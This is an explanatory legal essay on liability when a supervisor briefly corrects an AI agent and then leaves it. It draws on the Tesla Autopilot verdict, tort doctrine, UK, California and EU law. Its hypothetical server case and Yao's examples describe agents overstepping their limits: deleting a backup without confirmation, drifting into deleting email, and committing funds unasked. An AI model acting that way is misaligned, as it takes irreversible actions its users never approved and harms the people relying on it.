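No court seems to have ruled yet on a case where a person briefly corrected an AI agent and left it to finish. The closest well-known verdict concerns a car whose driver controlled the speed while the software steered.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control and its braking for obstacles, but the automatic steering kept working. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), citing the trade site Electrek, reported that McGee bent down to pick up his phone and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had been standing at the side of the road,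 according to Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025). She died and he was gravely injured.

Angulo and Benavides's estate sued Tesla. They argued that McGee had a misleading picture of Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash, according to Curley (2026) in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. The jury agreed with their complaint that Tesla let drivers switch on Autopilot away from highways, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict*. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the system and wasn't looking at the road. After the verdict, Tesla added that he had accepted responsibility "from day one", according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The same article reports that Tesla repeatedly denied having certain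 evidence until the plaintiffs' data expert found it. Tesla called this an honest mistake.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's 33% share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla owes in full because they punish its own conduct. Tesla's total is about $242.6 million. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury was instructed to consider what Tesla knew of the danger, how bad its misconduct was and how much money it had.

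Tesla has appealed, and in November 2026 it was still asking the federal appeal court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to vacate the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would help Tesla only if the court based it on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, which would cap the punitive damages at about $128 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

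A manufacturers' association has also told the court that the verdict punishes car makers for failing to prevent reckless driving, as Kang (2026) reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*. Whether makers must guard against careless users is the main question for AI agents too, since developers know that some overseers will be careless. The verdict suggests that taking over part of a machine's work doesn't release its maker from responsibility for the rest. But juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell how much McGee's use of the accelerator affected this jury's decision. McGee had also switched off a safeguard, whereas the supervisor's message in the server case added one. The supervisor would be more like McGee if she had turned off the agent's approval prompts and then looked away.

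### How comparative fault divides a loss

Under comparative fault, a jury gives a percentage to each party whose fault contributed to the harm. The American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment lists two considerations: the nature of each person's risky conduct, including how aware she was of the risk, and how strongly that conduct is connected with the harm. Neither comes with a formula, and jurors bring their own biases about people and machines.

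Florida applied several liability to Tesla, which means each party pays only its own percentage of the compensation. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole sum from any one party, who must then try to recover the others' shares. Tesla could have had to pay all $129 million in compensation under that rule and pursue McGee for his part.

Suppose the server fails the morning after the deletion and customers win $1 million. The jury assigns 20% of the fault to the supervisor, 50% to the company that employs her and 30% to the developer. As her employer, the company also pays the supervisor's share, so it owes $700,000 and the developer owes $300,000. If the developer is bankrupt, the customers lose its $300,000 under several liability, but can collect it from the company under joint and several liability. How the 70% divides between the supervisor and the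 company makes little difference to the customers.

The supervisor's fault can matter a great deal if the company sues the developer for its own loss, because it then counts against the company. Many states, including Florida since 2023, generally bar a negligence claim by anyone more than half at fault. On the figures above, the company is 70% at fault and recovers nothing. If the jury had assigned no fault to the supervisor and 50% to the developer, the company would have recovered half its loss. Software contracts also often limit such claims.

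### Whether closer oversight raises liability

Someone who hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. The retained-control rule, in Section 414 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, is an exception. A hirer who keeps control over any part of the work must use that control with reasonable care, and is liable if her failure to do so causes physical harm to others. For example, a factory owner who leaves the wiring to an electrician but decides when the power comes on must make that decision with reasonable care. A separate rule, the undertaking rule, covers duties that a person takes on by helping.

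Under the official comment on section 414, the rule applies only if the hirer kept so much control that the contractor isn't free to do the work in its own way. A general right to stop the work, inspect it, receive reports or make suggestions isn't enough. By analogy, the supervisor's stop button and her view of the screen wouldn't bring her under the rule. Her instruction to "use the old archives" comes closer, because she dictated where the agent was to find the space. It could give her a duty to check what the archives contained, but it is doubtful that one instruction about folders put her in charge of everything the agent did after the archives ran out.

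A cautious operator might still conclude that she is less likely to be liable if she doesn't supervise the agent. If she tells it to "free some space" and closes her laptop, she resembles a client who hires a contractor. If she picks the folders, she resembles an employer, who is liable for an employee's mistakes. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a standard account that defines control as the ability to assess an agent's performance, instruct it and dismiss it. The comparison with an employer has some force because the operator could do all three.

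The comparison with a contractor is weak because nobody can sue an AI agent. The law can excuse a hands-off client partly because the victim can sue the contractor instead, so a court has less reason to excuse an AI agent's operator for not supervising it closely. Failing to supervise can also be negligent in itself. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, developers and users are liable if their oversight or deployment of an AI system falls below a reasonable standard. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly suggests adapting agency law to cover those who design, deploy or supervise agents, but questions whether the usual requirement of foreseeable harm suits systems that are so hard to predict.

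Watching also makes a loss less likely. In the invented figures from earlier, the chance of losing the backup was 0.20 if the supervisor left and 0.05 if she stayed. Staying would lower her expected liability unless it made a court more than four times as likely to hold her liable after a loss. Nothing in the retained-control rule suggests an effect that large.

California's Supreme Court has narrowed the rule further for injured employees of contractors. In *Sandoval v. Qualcomm* (2021), it held that a hirer is liable to them only if she actually exercised the control she retained and thereby contributed affirmatively to the injury. If a court applied this to agents, a supervisor wouldn't be liable for a correction that failed to prevent a later mistake, but might be liable for a badly worded one that sent the agent to the backup.

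Correcting an agent leaves evidence that could be used against the supervisor. Her message proves that she knew at 13:58 that the agent had chosen the wrong folder. US federal courts don't accept safety measures taken after an injury as proof of negligence, partly so that people won't be afraid to take them. That rule doesn't protect her message, because she sent it before the loss. A supervisor who never looked could claim ignorance, though a jury might well judge her more harshly for not looking.

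### Sorting cases with the interaction log

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts decide agent cases from the log, using existing ideas from tort law. This is one scholar's proposal, and no court has adopted it. It relies on five variables, which apply to the deletion of the backup as follows.

| Variable | In the server case |
|---|---|
| Control | The supervisor chose the archives, and the agent chose the backup |
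| Authorisation | The agent's account allowed the deletion, but nobody approved it |
| Reliance | The supervisor relied on the agent after two minutes of good behaviour, and the company relied on her |
| Foreseeability | She had seen it choose the customer records, and the developer knew that it looks further when short of space |
| Deviation | The agent left the folder she had named but kept to the task of freeing space |

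Yao distinguishes three types of interaction. If a person controls every step, the AI system is a tool, and ordinary product law applies. In collaborative planning, the person usually sets the goal and the agent works out the means. (The roles can also be reversed, as when a lawyer files a brief containing cases a chatbot invented.) In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the goal with one nobody gave it.

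To decide which type a harmful step is, a court would ask four questions about the log. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of sub-goals or commands connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions? Did the agent take a high-risk action, such as one that was irreversible or affected third parties, without asking for confirmation?

For the deletion at 14:20, the answer to all four questions is yes. The agent's search for large files links the deletion to the supervisor's request for space, and its account had permission to delete the backup. The case therefore counts as collaborative planning. Yao compares such cases to hiring an independent contractor, so the supervisor's liability depends mainly on whether she controlled or knowingly approved the means. She did so for the archives but not for the backup. The developer or the deployer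 would then be the more likely defendant, because the agent could destroy a backup without asking.

Yao gives a similar example, in which a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the Davos forum. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao argues that a request for meetings doesn't authorise a payment of that size, but that comparative negligence may count against a user who knowingly gave an agent blanket authority to pay. In the server case, someone at the company, probably not the supervisor, gave the agent blanket authority to delete.

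Yao doesn't discuss brief corrections separately, but the categories apply to stages of a run rather than to whole incidents. The supervisor therefore had more control over the means between 13:58 and 14:17, when the agent was clearing the folder she had named, than afterwards. Yao also asks whether the operator of an agent that published an attack on a software maintainer ignored warning signs. In the supervisor's case, the agent's attempt on the customer records was such a sign, and it is a better reason to hold her liable than the control test provides.

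Yao's treatment of drift is less convincing. If an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own, which lawyers call a frolic, the employer is no longer liable for what the employee does. Yao applies this rule to agents and concludes that liability shifts from the user to the developer. Suppose the server agent reached its target and then began deleting staff email, which nobody had asked for. The supervisor wouldn't be liable merely because it was her agent. But if she had seen it open the mail folder before she left, she could still be at fault for leaving, just as an employer can be negligent in supervising an employee who goes on a frolic.

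Yao would also require developers to build agents that ask before high-risk acts, show how uncertain they are, regularly check that they are still pursuing the user's goal and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If the company that controlled the logs failed to keep them, a court could count their absence against it. Yao admits that people may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without thinking. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command, which suggests that this is a serious problem. A supervisor who carelessly approved the deletion would also be worse off than if the agent had not asked, because she would have authorised it.

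### The UK rules on handing over a car

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines control of a car as control of its motion, which excludes watching the road. Watching still affects who is responsible, because a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene at once. The official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) explains that a car that needs such monitoring to be safe or legal doesn't qualify as autonomous. The person in the driving seat of such a car remains an ordinary driver.

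In a qualifying car that the government has authorised, the person in position to drive is the "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on and she isn't controlling the car. She commits no offence through the way the car drives, for example if it speeds. These provisions cover criminal offences, not compensation. When the car needs her to drive, it issues a "transition demand". She must be able to perceive the demand, and the car must keep driving safely while giving her enough time to respond. When the time runs out, it must alert her again, and if she still hasn't taken over, it must deal with the situation safely.

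Her immunity ends when that period ends, unless the car then breaks the rule that it must cope safely without her. If she takes over and an offence results from something the car did earlier, she is still protected as long as she has since driven to the standard of a careful and competent driver. She has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, so the decisive facts are when the car made its demand, when the period ended and who was controlling the car at each moment.

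Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge who moves out of position to drive still legally counts as the driver until someone else takes her place or the feature is off. The supervisor's duty to watch likewise didn't end just because she left. But under section 49 of the Act, treating the user-in-charge as the driver doesn't mean treating her as having brought about everything the car does. A court could sensibly treat an AI agent's overseer the same way.

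These handover rules run from the machine to the person, with no matching rule for a person who intervenes briefly and gives control back. Suppose a driver nudges the wheel towards another lane and lets go, the feature resumes, and the car hits a cyclist a few seconds later. She can be prosecuted for careless steering during the nudge. But she was the user-in-charge when the car hit the cyclist, so a literal reading of the immunity would protect her for the collision, even though her nudge put the car in the cyclist's path. A court might avoid that result by treating the nudge and the collision as one act. The authorisation must also specify how the driver switches the feature on and off, which could determine whether a nudge counts as taking control.

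None of these protections applies yet, because the government can't authorise a car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the statement would come before it in 2027. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the whole system to be in place in the second half of that year. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services has been in force since May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.

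### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, they may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and present evidence of someone else's comparative fault.

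If customers sued in California, neither the supervisor nor the developer could use a responsibility gap as a defence by arguing that the agent made the decision. The customers would still have to prove negligence to hold either of them liable. The supervisor could argue that the archives had looked large enough, and the developer could argue that the supervisor ignored a warning.

The permitted and forbidden arguments will likely be hard to tell apart. "The agent chose the backup by itself" sounds like the forbidden defence, but it is also evidence about what the supervisor could foresee. A sensible reading of the statute would admit the fact and reject only the conclusion that nobody else is responsible for the harm. Liability would then depend on what each defendant did and could have expected. The statute gives no guidance on whether correcting the agent improves or worsens a user's legal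 position.

### The EU's product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't careless, and it expressly covers software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after its release. They must also consider its state when it left the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that still supplies updates can keep control of software long after the sale.

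Article 13 bears most directly on partial control. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the third party under national law. Under this rule, Tesla would have been liable for all of the Key Largo victims' compensation, not just 33%. An overseer's clumsy correction wouldn't reduce what a developer owed to an injured stranger. But if the overseer is the victim, a court may reduce or refuse her compensation because of her own fault.

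The directive wouldn't help the company in the server case, because only natural persons can claim. It also covers only death, injury, harm to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes, so a lost business backup wouldn't qualify. The loss of Summer Yue's private email might have qualified if she had been in Europe, but the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include OpenClaw.

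Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so it does not cover most agents already in use by then. The 1985 directive still governs older products, but lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

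Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act come closest to describing the supervisor's job. They apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applications. An agent that clears an ordinary company server probably isn't high-risk. Suppose instead that a recruiter sees an agent marking people down for career breaks as it ranks job applicants. She types "not that criterion, use the old ones" and leaves.

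Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Depending on the risk, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, avoid trusting it too much, override its results, and intervene or stop it safely. A correction that waits in a queue while the agent rejects applicants would be hard to reconcile with these requirements, as would a stop button that doesn't stop the agent's sub-agents.

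Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious enough risk even when used as instructed, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The decisive facts are therefore whether the recruiter had the training and authority to stop the system, and whether her employer gave her the time to watch it. An employer that sends her to a meeting during the run would struggle to show that it supported her.

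Neither article specifies how long an overseer must stay after correcting a system, or whether the overseer must then watch it more closely. Both would depend on the developer's instructions and on what counts as effective oversight of that system.

These duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

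The AI Act doesn't give an injured person a claim for compensation, but it may help someone who claims under the Product Liability Directive. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, although the manufacturer can rebut that presumption. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the failure of an overseer's correction to reach the system could become evidence against the developer.
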